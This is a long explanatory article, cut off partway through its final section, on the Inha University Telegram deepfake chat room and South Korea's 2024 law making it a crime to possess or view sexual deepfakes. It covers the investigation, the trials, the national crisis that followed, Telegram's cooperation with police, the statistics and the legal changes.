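# The Inha University Telegram deepfake room and South Korea's 2024 law on possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes

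## What the chat room was and how it came to light

In August 2024 South Korean newspapers reported that about 1,200 members of a chat room on the messaging app Telegram had been sharing sexual deepfakes of women from Inha University, in Incheon. Members put the faces of students and graduates on nude bodies and posted the women's phone numbers with the pictures. Incheon police had been looking for the person behind the room for months. Much of their evidence came from one of the victims, an Inha graduate who had entered the room to collect it. The case was one of several that set off a national crisis, and within weeks parliament had made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

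### Deepfakes, Telegram rooms and "acquaintance humiliation"

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording in which AI places a real person's face, body or voice into something that never happened. The word dates from 2017 and combines "deep learning", the technique behind the software, with "fake". The software often maps one face onto another, and the result can be "nearly indistinguishable from real photos or videos" (Asia News Network, *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn*). Making a sexual deepfake requires only ordinary photographs of the victim, the kind people put on social media, and a nude picture of somebody else. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study of deepfake sex crimes for the women's foundation of Gyeonggi province, cites a count by the security firm Security Hero in which 98 percent of the deepfake videos found online in 2023 were pornographic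 and 99 percent of the victims were women.

Any Telegram user can open a group and invite others by sharing a link. Incheon police explained how this room worked when they announced a series of arrests in April 2025 (The Asia Business Daily, *15 Arrested for Distributing Synthetic Nude Photos of University Alumni*). The creator set up the group and advertised the link, and an open-ended number of people joined through it. The creator then made the most active members administrators and encouraged the others to spread the material to other Telegram rooms. The group also had a reserve room, which it called a "shelter", in case the main one shut down. Members did not need to know each other's names. Police said they could not easily identify account holders because Telegram keeps its servers outside South Korea.

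Koreans call such groups *jiin neungyok* ("acquaintance humiliation") rooms. New Lines Magazine describes them as closed Telegram chats whose only purpose is to make and share deepfakes of women and girls. The victims are people the offenders know, such as classmates. The label predates the current technology, and 백 and 박 trace it to the mid-2010s, when digital sexual violence first drew public attention in South Korea. They object that it takes the offender's point of view, since the man posting the picture wants to humiliate.

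Finding a better name has proved hard. The statute has used "false video" since 2020. Victim support centres file the cases under "synthesis and editing", while Gyeonggi's own services prefer "illegal synthesis", to make clear that the practice is against the law. 백 and 박 like that "false video" covers both crude and sophisticated fakes, but think it hides the sexual exploitation. "Deepfake sex crime" is too narrow, and may lead people to think that only AI fakes are criminal. 백 and 박 suggest "sexual composite" as one alternative. The focus on AI matters in the Inha case because police say the room's alleged operator used photo-editing programs as well as deepfake software.

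Kim Yeo-jin, who heads the Korea Cyber Sexual Violence Response Center, doubted that even "digital sex crime" was the right term. Kim spoke at an emergency rally on 6 September 2024, and the text is in YWCA's *텔레그램 딥페이크 성폭력 대응 긴급집회 발언문 모음* (2024), a collection of the day's speeches. The law's test is "sexual desire or shame", so it judges the offence by obscenity and leaves out the misogyny that Kim sees behind it.

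### What members posted

The fullest description of the room's contents is in The Asia Business Daily's August 2024 column *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*. Most of the victims were current students or graduates of Inha. Along with composite nudes, members posted victims' contact details, student ID numbers and faked recordings of their voices saying words such as "slave" and "master". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telegram chat rooms used for deepfake sexual exploitation of young women* calls this "deepvoice". Members also shared home addresses, according to Lee's *Police probe Telegram chat room sharing explicit photos of Inha University students*. They voted to choose the next victim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *1,000 University Students Shared 'Deepfake Videos' in Chat Room for 4 Years*, one of the earliest reports of the case.

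Police said in 2025 that the suspects had taken photographs and personal information from the women's Instagram accounts and from blogs on Naver, the Korean web portal. The title of one room combined a university's name and a woman's name with the words "public exposure room", so newcomers could see her name and where she studied before opening any pictures.

Accounts differ on when the activity began. Newspapers in August 2024 gave 2020 as the starting date, some adding "reportedly". In April 2025, police said that the alleged operator had also created the room, and the earliest offences they attributed to the group were from November 2022. There may have been an earlier room, members may have carried over older pictures, or the 2020 date may have been wrong.

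### From pictures to phone calls

The women might never have learned of the deepfakes in the closed chat room, but their phone numbers appeared next to the images, and some of the room's 1,200 members called them. One victim told reporters, "I received dozens of calls and messages every day", and said that callers left abusive messages when she did not answer. Some victims received threats. Yang writes in *Toughen the punishment on deepfake sex crimes*, a newspaper column from the week after the story broke, that a suspect contacted one of the women, apparently to tip her off about the pictures, and then posted her reaction for the other members to read.

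Korean support workers call the harm that follows the original offence "secondary harm". When personal details leak along with the images, 백 and 박 write, strangers contact the victim through one channel after another, press her to confirm that it is her, demand to meet, or threaten to spread the pictures further. Even a well-meant warning can hurt her. In training material that 백 and 박 reproduce, a woman who was covertly filmed says the worst part was that whenever she had started to recover, someone would write to ask "is this you?" 백 and 박 therefore advise anyone who comes across such images to consult a specialist centre or report them to the authorities, and not to contact the victim.

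That seems right as general advice, but it would have had a drawback at Inha, because the graduate who exposed the room learned of it through exactly this kind of message.

### The graduate's investigation

In The Asia Business Daily's account, strangers began writing to her repeatedly in late 2023 with the same question: "I saw you in the chatroom; is that really you?" She went straight to Michuhol police station, which covers the district of Incheon where the university is. Her complaint did not lead police to the people running the room.

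Accounts differ on what the university did next. Yoon (2024), in *Police probe online sex crime at Incheon university*, reports that the school formally requested an investigation in February 2024, and other coverage agrees. The university's own chronology, given to the press on 20 August and reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Unrelated to the Perpetrator but Called 'Inha Daebang'*, shows it mostly seeking advice and making referrals in February. On 20 February, Inha's Human Rights Center asked a "Digital Sexual Crime Prevention Center" (probably the support centre that the city of Incheon opened in 2021) how to report and handle online sex crimes, and reported the room. The Human Rights Center also put the graduates among the victims in touch with outside support and told them they could come back if they needed more help. The chronology records a request to the Incheon police cyber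 unit only on 29 July, and attributes it to a victim who had by then identified more current students in the pictures.

In March 2024 police detained a man who had downloaded fakes from the room and passed them on, but the operators remained unknown. At the time, Korean police could go undercover in digital sex crime cases only when the victims were minors, and these victims were adults. The graduate instead entered the room herself, where members were circulating fake nudes of her, and gathered evidence that she gave to the police.

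Yang writes that she kept this up for a year. That does not fit with messages that started at the end of 2023, about eight months before the story broke. Police date the first complaint from any victim to April 2023. Another woman may have come forward before the graduate did, or the messages to the graduate may have begun earlier than the newspaper reported. If the April date is correct, police had known of the abuse for about sixteen months when the public first heard of it.

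On 19 August 2024 the cyber unit of the Incheon Metropolitan Police Agency confirmed that it was investigating the room's operator, and by the next day the national press was covering the case. Foreign coverage tended to leave out the graduate's role. Fortune (2024) reported that "a police investigation found" the group chat, but the graduate, herself a victim, had learned of it through messages from strangers and then led the police to it.

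### How many women

The August reports give victim counts that range from four to more than thirty. Most of the spread comes from counting different things.

| Count | Where it appears | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Police, 19 August 2024, in Lee | Women whom investigators had identified by then; only some were Inha students |
| 20 | Lee, as a report that police were still checking | Members of a single Inha student club |
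| Over 20 | Yang | Inha students, with no breakdown |
| At least 30 | Yoon | Current and former Inha students |
| 17 | Police, April 2025, in The Asia Business Daily | Women from the alleged operator's own university whose faces the operator used |

The figure of four is the firmest of those from August 2024 but also the least informative, because it reflects only how far detectives had got. The twenty from one club may well be among the thirty. Yoon gives no source for the thirty and says in the same article that the exact number of victims was unknown. A week later, Asia News Network reported "more than 30 female students", which looks like the same figure with the mention of graduates dropped.

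The 2025 figure of seventeen covers the women whom police connected to one suspect at one university, so it does not necessarily mean that the earlier reports exaggerated. The same account mentions many other victims, some acquaintances of the suspects and some strangers, but does not give a number.

### Who the members were

Telegram's member count is a count of accounts, and in August 2024 police could name the people behind very few of them. Lee mentions the detained man and two other participants. Some journalists nonetheless described the members as students. Yang wrote that "more than 1,200 students" had joined, and an Asia Business Daily headline referred to "1,000 University Students", although police, according to the article itself, had yet to determine who the participants were. Nobody had grounds for either statement. The room was linked to Inha through the women its members targeted.

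In a statement on 20 August, the university objected to the phrase "Inha University chatroom" and asked the public not to mistake the thousand or so participants for its students. It said that the offenders confirmed so far had no connection with the university, and that no current student or graduate had operated the room. It promised to keep taking reports from victims, arrange counselling, and give legal help against malicious comments online.

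Lee confirms the university's statement that the man police had detained had no tie to Inha. But the university also said that the operator was not from Inha, which it could hardly have known, since police had told reporters only the day before that they did not know who the operator was. Yang soon contradicted the university's broader denial too, writing that one of two suspects police had caught was an Inha student, and that they let him go because he said he had only looked, which was not a crime at the time. That detail deserves some caution, because the same column contains the mistake about the 1,200 students.

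Stronger evidence came in April 2025, when police said that the alleged operator, a 24-year-old graduate student, had taken a first degree at the victims' university before moving to another for postgraduate study. The Asia Business Daily did not name the university, but its article includes the man detained in March 2024, which links the arrests to the room of the previous summer. Kyunghyang Shinmun named Inha in a headline preserved in the OECD's *Incheon Deepfake Porn Scandal Involving University Alumni* (2025), a page in its database of AI incidents. That headline describes the suspect as a student still enrolled at Inha, so the two papers disagree about the suspect's status. Either way, if the police have the right person, the room's operator came from Inha, which had ruled this out.

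## The police investigation and the trials

Police took about two years to find this suspect. They later said the first victim came to them in April 2023, and they announced the arrests on 2 April 2025. When the story broke in August 2024, the Incheon cyber unit had caught one man for passing on the fakes but had not identified the person who ran the room. Police told The Asia Business Daily that Telegram was "difficult to trace" and that they could not discuss details of the investigation.

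Members kept posting in the meantime. The offences police eventually attributed to the group ran from November 2022 to August 2024, and about three quarters of that period came after the first complaint.

### The Telegram explanation

To identify the user of an account on a Korean website, detectives can ask a company under the jurisdiction of Korean courts. But Telegram keeps its servers abroad, and Gulf News' *A toxic combination of Telegram, AI tech, and lax laws* describes the company as "famed for its reluctance to cooperate with authorities". South Korean police blamed Telegram for their low prosecution rates.

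Telegram's foreign servers did hinder the police, but they cannot fully explain the earlier lack of progress, because the servers were still abroad in April 2025, when police had fifteen suspects. By then, according to The Asia Business Daily, police had assigned 26 investigators to a dedicated team, which they formed as more victims came forward. The national police had also started a crackdown on deepfakes in late August 2024 and opened an inquiry into Telegram. The newspaper does not explain how detectives identified the operator, so it is hard to tell how much the extra staff mattered compared with other possible factors, such as new evidence from victims or a suspect's carelessness. But police could have assigned more detectives without Telegram's help.

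According to Yang, the graduate decided to enter the room and collect evidence herself because the police claimed they could not identify anyone. Other victims had similar complaints. A woman whom a fellow student at Seoul National University had targeted with deepfakes in 2021 told AFP that Telegram was no excuse and that police had required her to gather all the evidence, Gulf News reports. In another Incheon case, from the same summer, teachers found that a student had apparently put their faces on nude photographs. The police response was lukewarm, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Reluctant... Teacher Victim of Deepfake Catches Perpetrator Themselves*, so the teachers identified the student themselves from the classroom background and the composition of a picture.

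The teachers' case is awkward for the police because examining a photograph in that way requires nothing from Telegram. But it was much easier to solve than the Inha case, since the teachers knew the building and the people in it. Incheon police also could not yet legally go undercover for adult victims, as the graduate did.

When police announced the arrests in 2025, an official said that the group had used Telegram to avoid tracking "while studying police investigation techniques". According to a Korean headline from that day, listed on the OECD's page about the case, the group boasted that nobody would ever catch them. The official also promised victims counselling, legal support and help deleting the material from the internet. The Asia Business Daily's report of the announcement does not mention the graduate's evidence, so it is unclear whether her work helped police find the operator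 or only the man they had caught the year before.

### The first conviction

That man had drawn attention to himself outside the room. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake' Synthetic Photo Distribution and Stalking, 1-Year Prison Sentence in Second Trial* gives only his surname, Yoo. He had downloaded fakes of one woman from the room, and in November and December 2023 he sent them eight times to people she knew. Over about a month he also contacted the woman ten times, including six phone calls. When she did not pick up, he texted her. One message read "I don't want to go to the police station". He also sent her a fake nude of someone she knew.

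Police detained Yoo in March 2024, and prosecutors indicted him the same month. The main charges were stalking, which has its own statute in South Korea, and "editing and distribution of false videos" under the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act. The second charge covers both making and spreading fakes, but Yoo was reported only to have downloaded pictures and forwarded them. In June the trial court sentenced him to a year in prison.

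Yoo said in his defense that he had been trying to tell the woman about the room. The court found this implausible and called it a desperate attempt to reduce his responsibility. After he messaged her, the woman warned him to leave her alone, and he responded by boasting in the Telegram group that he was in touch with her. Yoo is probably the suspect in Yang's column who tipped off a victim and then showed the other members her reaction.

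Yoo's excuse that he wanted to warn the woman does not explain why he sent the pictures to her acquaintances, and one message would have been enough for a warning. Still, the excuse is not absurd, because the graduate did learn of the room from strangers' messages. She may have been the woman Yoo was writing to, since The Asia Business Daily's August 2024 column seems to treat them as the same person and the dates fit.

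The court also knew what Yoo had written inside a closed group. The graduate may well have supplied his messages, since she was collecting evidence there, but police could also have found them on Yoo's phone.

On 21 November 2024 the Seoul High Court upheld Yoo's one-year sentence. The judges cited the nature of the crime, another previous conviction that had come to light during the appeal, and the fact that the victim had not forgiven him. Yoo must also complete 40 hours of treatment programmes on stalking and sexual violence, and for three years he may not work at institutions for children, teenagers or people with disabilities.

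Yoo was sentenced to a year in prison, and few deepfake offenders at the time got even that. The Asia Business Daily counted 71 trial and appeal rulings on deepfake crimes between 2020 and 2023, and only four ended in prison sentences. The comparison is rough because Yoo's sentence also covered the stalking, and a court might have been more lenient if it had considered only the pictures.

### The member who said he only looked

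Police also caught and released a second member of the room, the Inha student who, according to Yang, told them he had only viewed the images. The Asia Business Daily confirms that a second participant was not prosecuted because the law then required a clear intent to distribute.

Yoo and the student had been in the same room, and Yoo went to prison because he had forwarded the pictures and pestered the woman in them. The student may not have been telling the truth, since any member who knew the law had a reason to say that he had only looked. Police who doubted him would have needed proof that he had made or shared something.

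By late August 2024, police had identified three or four members, including Yoo. Lee and Yoon both mention two others. A week later, Yang reported two suspects under investigation in addition to Yoo and the student, who may have been one of the two that Lee and Yoon mention.

### The arrests of April 2025

In April 2025 police announced that they had caught fifteen people and were holding eight of them in custody, though headlines said that all fifteen had been arrested. The eight included the alleged operator, whom the Asia Business Daily calls "A". They also seem to include Yoo, since the newspaper describes him as the first person police detained. The other seven, including a 25-year-old, remained free while under investigation. By the day of the announcement police had passed eleven of the fifteen cases to prosecutors, who decide in South Korea whether to bring charges, and they expected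 to send the other four soon.

The group was accused of editing and distributing false videos. Police said that its members had made sexual fakes 90 times and distributed them about 270 times, an average of about three times per fake. *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*, Seol's report on the national police's results two weeks later, misstates the second figure as "about 270 deepfake videos", and the fakes that The Asia Business Daily describes are photographs.

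Seventeen women from A's former university were among the victims, although at least one headline on the OECD's page gives seventeen as the total for "alumnae and acquaintances", so the number from the university could be slightly lower. A Maeil Business Newspaper headline on the same page says the group also made "registration cards", with the word before "registration" blanked out.

More than half of the Incheon group was detained, an unusually high share. Seol reports that police across the country caught 963 people for deepfake crimes between 28 August 2024 and 31 March 2025 and detained 59 of them, or about 6 percent. Age explains part of the gap, since 669 of the 963 were teenagers, but even if all 59 detainees were adults, only one adult in five would have been detained. The authorities evidently considered the Incheon suspects more dangerous than most, or more likely to flee or destroy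 evidence.

### Who did what in the room

Police described three roles in the group: creator, administrator and participant. A was the creator and, according to police, also made fakes from photographs of the seventeen women.

A promoted the most active participants to administrator, which gave members a reason to post. The arrangement also makes it hard to assign blame by role, because a participant who forwarded pictures to other Telegram rooms, as A encouraged members to do, was distributing them just as an administrator might. Police said that accomplices, some of them apparently graduate students too, also made fakes from photographs and personal details that victims had put online.

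The Asia Business Daily does not say how many of the fifteen were administrators, and it mentions no separate charge for setting up or running the room. To seek a heavier sentence for A than for the others, prosecutors would presumably have had to rely on the number of fakes and A's leading part in spreading them.

### Matching the arrests to the Inha room

The Asia Business Daily's report on the arrests does not name Inha, but it very likely concerns the Inha case. The first detainee in the report matches Yoo in the month of his detention, the offence and the sentence, and in November 2024 the same newspaper had described Yoo's appeal as part of the "Inha University Deepfake" case. Kyunghyang Shinmun's headline names Inha. The same Incheon cyber unit handled both investigations, and the last offences in the 2025 account date from August 2024, the month the press exposed the room.

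Accounts still differ on whether the abuse started in 2020 or in November 2022. The later date marks the first offence that police attributed to these fifteen people, so the room may have opened earlier. But a start in late 2022 seems more likely, because it puts the first complaint only five months later. If A created the room, as police say, a start in 2020 would mean that A was about 19 and ran it for some three years before any victim complained. The 2020 date also dates from before police had identified the operator.

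There may have been more than one room. Seol writes of "Telegram channels" that used victims' names and universities, and the room title that police gave as an example has space for only one woman's name. The figure of 1,200 members could therefore refer to one large room or several smaller ones that shared many members.

### Fifteen suspects and 1,200 members

Police caught fifteen people, about one for every eighty of the 1,200 accounts in the room. The share of offenders caught may be higher, because some people may have had several accounts and many members may have only viewed the deepfakes, which was then legal if the victims were adults.

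The apparent lack of stalking charges against the other callers is harder to excuse. Yoo's case shows that a court could convict a member of stalking without establishing who made the pictures, yet The Asia Business Daily mentions only false-video offences in connection with the other suspects. Police may not have been able to identify the callers. The stalking law may also have suited the case poorly, because it punishes repeated conduct. If many men each call a woman once, she suffers much as she would from a single stalker, but it is doubtful that any of them has committed the offence.

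Newspapers do not appear to have reported a verdict on A or any suspect other than Yoo. Courts have probably ruled on at least some of them by now, since Yoo's case took only about three months from indictment to judgment, although a case with more defendants normally takes longer. The claim that A created and ran the room therefore rests on what police said in April 2025.

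## How the case became part of a national crisis

The press reported on the Inha room on 20 August 2024. A week later, President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered the authorities to investigate sexual deepfakes thoroughly, and police announced a seven-month crackdown. The Inha case added to the alarm, but the timing doesn't show that it set off the crisis, because another university's case had come first and several more discoveries followed within days.

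### The Seoul National University case

In May 2024 Korean media reported that graduates of Seoul National University (SNU), one of the country's top universities, had been making sexual deepfakes of women they knew and sharing them on Telegram. The media called it the "SNU Nth Room" case, a name taken from earlier Telegram rooms in which men had sexually exploited dozens of women and girls. 백 and 박 write that the offenders made about 2,000 fakes and posted them in dozens of groups. Police identified 61 victims, 12 of them from the university.

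In October 2024 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced the main defendant, a 39-year-old SNU graduate, to ten years in prison, and a graduate of SNU's law school to four. A higher court may since have changed these sentences. The judges said the men had "selected their victims like prey", according to The Korea Times' *Main perpetrator in 'SNU Nth Room' case sentenced to 10 years*. The main defendant had also sent fakes to victims to mock them. The victims' lawyer found it unusual that the court gave exactly what prosecutors had asked for. The court ruled two months into the crisis, and it is hard to know whether it would have been as severe before the crisis began.

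### Seven days in August

The Inha room showed that the SNU case was not isolated. The room had 1,200 members, so it was harder to explain as the work of a few resentful men than the SNU case was. *텔레그램 딥페이크 성착취물 사건에 대한 언론 보도 프레임 분석* (2025), a Sogang University master's thesis on 330 newspaper articles about the Telegram cases, calls the room the "Inha version" of the SNU case.

Over the following weekend, a list of about 300 schools and universities spread on X. It came from a Telegram room where people reported suspected deepfakes, according to Daum News' *Police investigate deepfake porn at schools nationwide*. An X account compiled another list from school names that appeared when chat rooms exposed victims' details. By 26 August it had 222 entries: 160 high schools, 61 middle schools and one elementary school. The Asia Business Daily's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools* also described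 ten regional Telegram rooms where members looked for others who knew the same woman, then made and traded fakes of her. *Gov't, public and parents on alert as deepfake sex crimes rise* (우, 2024) reports that a middle-school student marked more than 500 suspected locations on a map, which drew over 3 million visits within a day.

The newspaper Hankyoreh, meanwhile, was investigating rooms where boys and young men shared fakes of classmates, teachers and colleagues. Times Higher Education's *Korean universities rocked by deepfake pornography scandal* (2024) begins its account of the crisis with that investigation, mentions SNU as an earlier scandal and leaves out Inha. *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes*, a Yonhap story in The Korea Times, says the SNU case brought the issue to public attention. Asia News Network gives Inha more weight, reporting that nationwide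 concern "grew further" after the room was discovered and that reports of other rooms followed.

"Grew further" seems about right. The SNU case had been public for three months without a presidential order, and Yoon issued one within a week of the Inha reports. But the lists of schools probably influenced the government's first steps more than the Inha case did. On the day of Yoon's order, the education ministry asked all 17 regional education offices to look for cases in schools, whereas the women in the Inha room were university students and graduates. The Inha room was also not the largest campus room. Asia News Network mentions two others, with 1,800 and 3,500 active members, where users shared fakes of women at their own universities.

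The crisis would probably have come without the Inha case, though perhaps not that week. Nobody can know whether so many people would have searched for other deepfake rooms if they had not just read about this one.

Reports of deepfake sex crimes to South Korean police were rising well before the Inha story. Police received 297 from January to July 2024, compared with 180 in all of 2023. By late September the 2024 total had reached 812, including 367 since the crackdown began on 28 August, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). That leaves 148 reports for the first 27 days of August, about four times the weekly rate from January to July. The surge therefore started before the crackdown, but the figures do not show how many of the 148 reports came before 20 August.

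### Fear, protest and a change of subject

Many women took down their photographs from social media. When the education ministry surveyed 2,145 middle and high school students that November, 97 percent had heard of the school cases, and 86 percent of the girls and 63 percent of the boys said the cases made them anxious. People also circulated lists of supposed offenders. 우 reports that a mother of two received threats after someone wrongly added her Instagram account to one of these lists.

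On 29 August nearly 70 students and members of women's groups gathered at Gangnam Station in Seoul and chanted "Deepfakes are not a game!" Kim Su-jeong, who directs a women's counselling centre, objected to telling women to remove their pictures and wanted the government to teach offenders that their behaviour was wrong.

Women's groups blamed sexism and accused Yoon's government of letting the problem grow. Gong (2024) shows in *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* that they had some grounds for this. Yoon had said that structural sexism no longer existed and had promised to abolish the gender equality ministry, which had been without a minister since February. The government's draft budget for 2025 also cut funding for the state centre that deletes online sexual abuse material, although the centre's workload was rising.

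On 6 November the government published a plan with 29 measures on punishment, online platforms, victim support and education. A month later Yoon declared martial law, and the impeachment and change of government that followed pushed deepfakes out of the news. The police crackdown ended in March 2025, and the police announced its overall results on 17 April, as Seol reported at the time. 백 and 박 are therefore unfair to complain that the police did not even issue a press release on the results.

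### How many offenders and how many victims

One Telegram channel reportedly had over 220,000 members and a program that turned an ordinary photograph into a nude. Like the Inha room's 1,200, this figure is a count of accounts, whose owners can be anywhere in the world, and joining a channel does not prove that someone made a fake. It seems unlikely that all the members were Korean, because they would have made up about one in fourteen of South Korea's roughly 3.16 million active Telegram users in July 2023.

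The Asia Business Daily's estimate better reflects the size of the Korean scene. The newspaper counted 8,397 members in the ten regional rooms, and about 20,000 when it included a nationwide room and the university rooms. Even this total may be too high, because the newspaper counted people once for each room they were in, and members used a separate room of nearly 8,000 to swap links to the others. It may also be too low, because most of the rooms had closed by then and the newspaper thought it had missed many smaller ones.

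Even a small number of offenders could have many victims. Police accused one man in his twenties of making and distributing 279 deepfake videos in about three months, with as many as 246 victims.

A different weakness of the school lists is that a school could appear on them because somebody reported a rumour. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* notes that nobody had formally verified the lists. The education ministry counted 434 reports and 617 victims between January and 6 September 2024, and referred 350 of the reports to police. A teachers' union found about 520 cases in two days, but its count included "indirect" harm.

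The ministry's figure of 617 is surely too low as a count of victims. In its November survey, 2.8 percent of students said someone had used their image in a deepfake of this kind. Those were only about sixty students, and they could have been mistaken, but the same share of all students would be many times the ministry's figure. The lists may therefore have named schools where nothing had happened, while official reports missed most of the students affected.

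Another common statistic is Security Hero's finding that 53 percent of the people in deepfake pornography were Korean. The figure mostly reflects the international fame of Korean singers and has little to do with classmates, since 94 percent of the victims the firm could identify worked in entertainment.

### Telegram starts to answer the police

On 2 September 2024 police said they had opened a preliminary inquiry into whether Telegram had abetted the spread of sexual deepfakes. They had never investigated the company before, according to The Korea Times (2024). Woo Jong-soo, the head of the National Office of Investigation, conceded that Telegram "does not readily provide investigation data", such as account information. French authorities had detained Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, nine days before the announcement over criminal use of the platform.

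The next day the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), the regulator then responsible for having illegal online content removed, announced that Telegram had deleted 25 items at its request. According to the KCSC's account in DW's *South Korea* (2024), Telegram called the situation "unfortunate" and apologised for "miscommunication". Telegram's spokesperson told Gong only that the company had been "actively removing content reported from Korea" and would continue.

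At a two-day meeting with the KCSC in late September, Telegram promised to delete illegal material promptly on request and agreed with the commission to set up a second hotline, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Telegram "Zero Tolerance for Deepfake Sexual Crimes"*. Around the same time, police told AFP that Telegram had responded to them for the first time since they began asking for information about its users.

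Telegram has since handed over user data. It answered more than 95 percent of Korean requests from October 2024 to June 2025, according to police figures cited in Choi's *Telegram increases cooperation with South Korean police in criminal investigations* (2025). It provided over 1,000 sets of data, including subscriber details and logs of the IP addresses people had connected from. The Korea Times' *Telegram assists police crackdown, but offenders move to other encrypted apps* (2025) reports that by March 2025 police had used such data to arrest a key operator of a group with 234 victims, the first arrest of its kind.

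When Incheon police announced the fifteen arrests in the Inha case, they still blamed Telegram's foreign servers. By then the company had been responding to Korean police for about six months, and its data may well have helped identify some of the suspects.

Durov's arrest probably did more than the Korean inquiry to change Telegram's behaviour. Choi writes that the company revised its privacy policy and its dealings with police worldwide, and a dispute with one country's regulator would hardly explain changes that broad. But the two events were so close together that their effects are difficult to separate.

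Telegram's cooperation has limited effect because some offenders moved to other encrypted apps. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (August 2026) reported that foreign platforms had answered 58 percent of 26,697 police requests for data. The figure combines messaging services with other platforms, so it does not show that Telegram has become less helpful. When a foreign site ignores a removal request, the regulator can ask Korean internet providers to block the site, but the material stays online abroad. South Korea was also invited in 2023 to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that makes it easier for countries to share evidence of cybercrime, but it has not joined.

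### The figures from 2023 to 2026

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to police | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) | – | – |
| False-video offences recorded by police | 168 | 550 | 1,553 (November 2024 to October 2025) | – |
| KCSC removal requests | 7,187 | 23,107 | 15,808 | 17,378 (January to August) |

백 and 박 calculate that reports to police rose by 436 percent in 2024, but the real increase was larger because they compare all of 2023 with only part of 2024, ending in October. Much of the increase reflected public attention. Over half of the 964 reports came after the crackdown began, and Woo attributed the first spike to more victims coming forward. The daily average then fell from 17.57 in mid-September to 2.86 in late October, according to The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024). The late October average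 was still about twice the rate from before August.

The 550 offences for 2024 are fewer than the 964 reports. One likely reason is that police record many fakes of minors under the separate law on child sexual exploitation. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives both counts for the following year, with 1,553 false-video offences, or 1,827 deepfake offences when fakes of minors recorded under that law are included. By the narrower count, offences nearly tripled. But the two periods overlap by two months, and the October 2024 amendment had made more conduct criminal, so some of the 1,553 would not have been offences a year earlier.

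The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) gives another series, in which deepfake "cases" rise from 52 in 2022 to 548 in 2024. The 2022 figure matches the police count of teenage suspects for that year, so the series almost certainly counts suspects.

The KCSC figures for 2025 and 2026 come from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026), which describes them as counts of videos sent to the regulator for review. They appear to belong to the same series as the removal requests, because the newspaper's numbers for 2021 to 2023 match the KCSC's and its number for 2024 differs by two.

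If so, the first eight months of 2026 had about 10 percent more items than all of 2025, and at that pace the year would end at around 26,000, above the 2024 peak. The fall in 2025 may not mean that fewer fakes were online, because a new body replaced the KCSC that autumn and the changeover could have slowed the work. The 2024 peak is also partly due to increased monitoring, since the KCSC said that August that it would double the staff assigned to it.

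The regulator counts pieces of content, and one woman may appear in dozens of them. Figures from the national victim support centre are closer to a count of people. The centre handled 423 cases of "synthesis and editing" in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024.

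## What the law punished before and after the 2024 amendment

In August 2024, South Korean law punished people for spreading sexual deepfakes of adults or making them in order to spread them, but not for keeping or watching them. Parliament voted to change this less than six weeks after the first reports on the Inha room, and the new rules took effect on 16 October.

### Article 14-2 in August 2024

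Parliament added Article 14-2 to the Sexual Crimes Punishment Act in March 2020. 백 and 박 print its old and new wording side by side. Both versions cover editing, synthesising or processing a photograph, video or sound recording of a real person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse "sexual desire or shame". The article does not mention AI, and Han Min-kyung's 2024 study of 124 trial judgments, which 백 and 박 summarise, found more crude composites than sophisticated fakes. Because the article includes voice recordings, it could also cover the faked voices in the Inha room if a court found them sexual enough.

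Until October 2024, making such material was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it. The statute defines distribution broadly, to include selling, lending, providing and public display, so planning to send a picture to one friend was arguably enough. But prosecutors had to prove that intent, and a man who said he had made the pictures for himself could escape conviction unless there was other evidence, such as messages offering them to someone. Han found that this requirement often decided whether a defendant was guilty and that judges interpreted it strictly.

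The maximum penalty was five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. The same maximum applied to distributing a fake, even if the person shown had agreed to its creation but not its release.

The article did not make it a crime to possess or view deepfakes. Under other laws, buying, possessing or watching sexual exploitation material of minors carried at least a year in prison. Since May 2020, possessing or watching sexual footage of adults that someone had filmed or released without their consent, such as hidden-camera footage, had carried up to three years. Watching a deepfake of an adult was still not an offence.

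Lawmakers could have known about this gap well before the Inha case. The Asia Business Daily reported in 2022 that viewers had escaped punishment because the victims were adults (*Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished*). A police official told the newspaper that there seemed to have been too little discussion of deepfakes when parliament wrote the law.

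### What parliament changed

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the amendment on 25 September 2024 with support from both main parties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024). The full assembly passed it the next day by 241 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The Cabinet approved it on 10 October, and the government promulgated it on 16 October. The Ministry of Justice (2024) lists it as Act No. 20459.

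| Conduct | Penalty in August 2024 | Penalty from 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake | Up to 5 years or 50 million won, if for the purpose of distribution | Up to 7 years or 50 million won, whatever the purpose |
| Distributing a fake | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing online for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing | None | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |

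Courts can still increase the maximum sentence by half for people who habitually make or distribute sexual deepfakes, but not for those who habitually view them. Habitual making now carries up to ten and a half years in prison.

The amendment also added a mention of sexual deepfakes to Article 14-3, on threats. The article already set a minimum of one year in prison for threatening someone with sexual recordings.

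### Five men in one room

Suppose that five men use a Telegram room like Inha's, and that all the women in the pictures are adults.

Before the amendment, a man who made sexual deepfakes of a former classmate and kept them to himself was guilty only if he intended to distribute them, and not having done so would have helped his defence. The amendment removed the requirement of intent, so he is now guilty as soon as he makes them.

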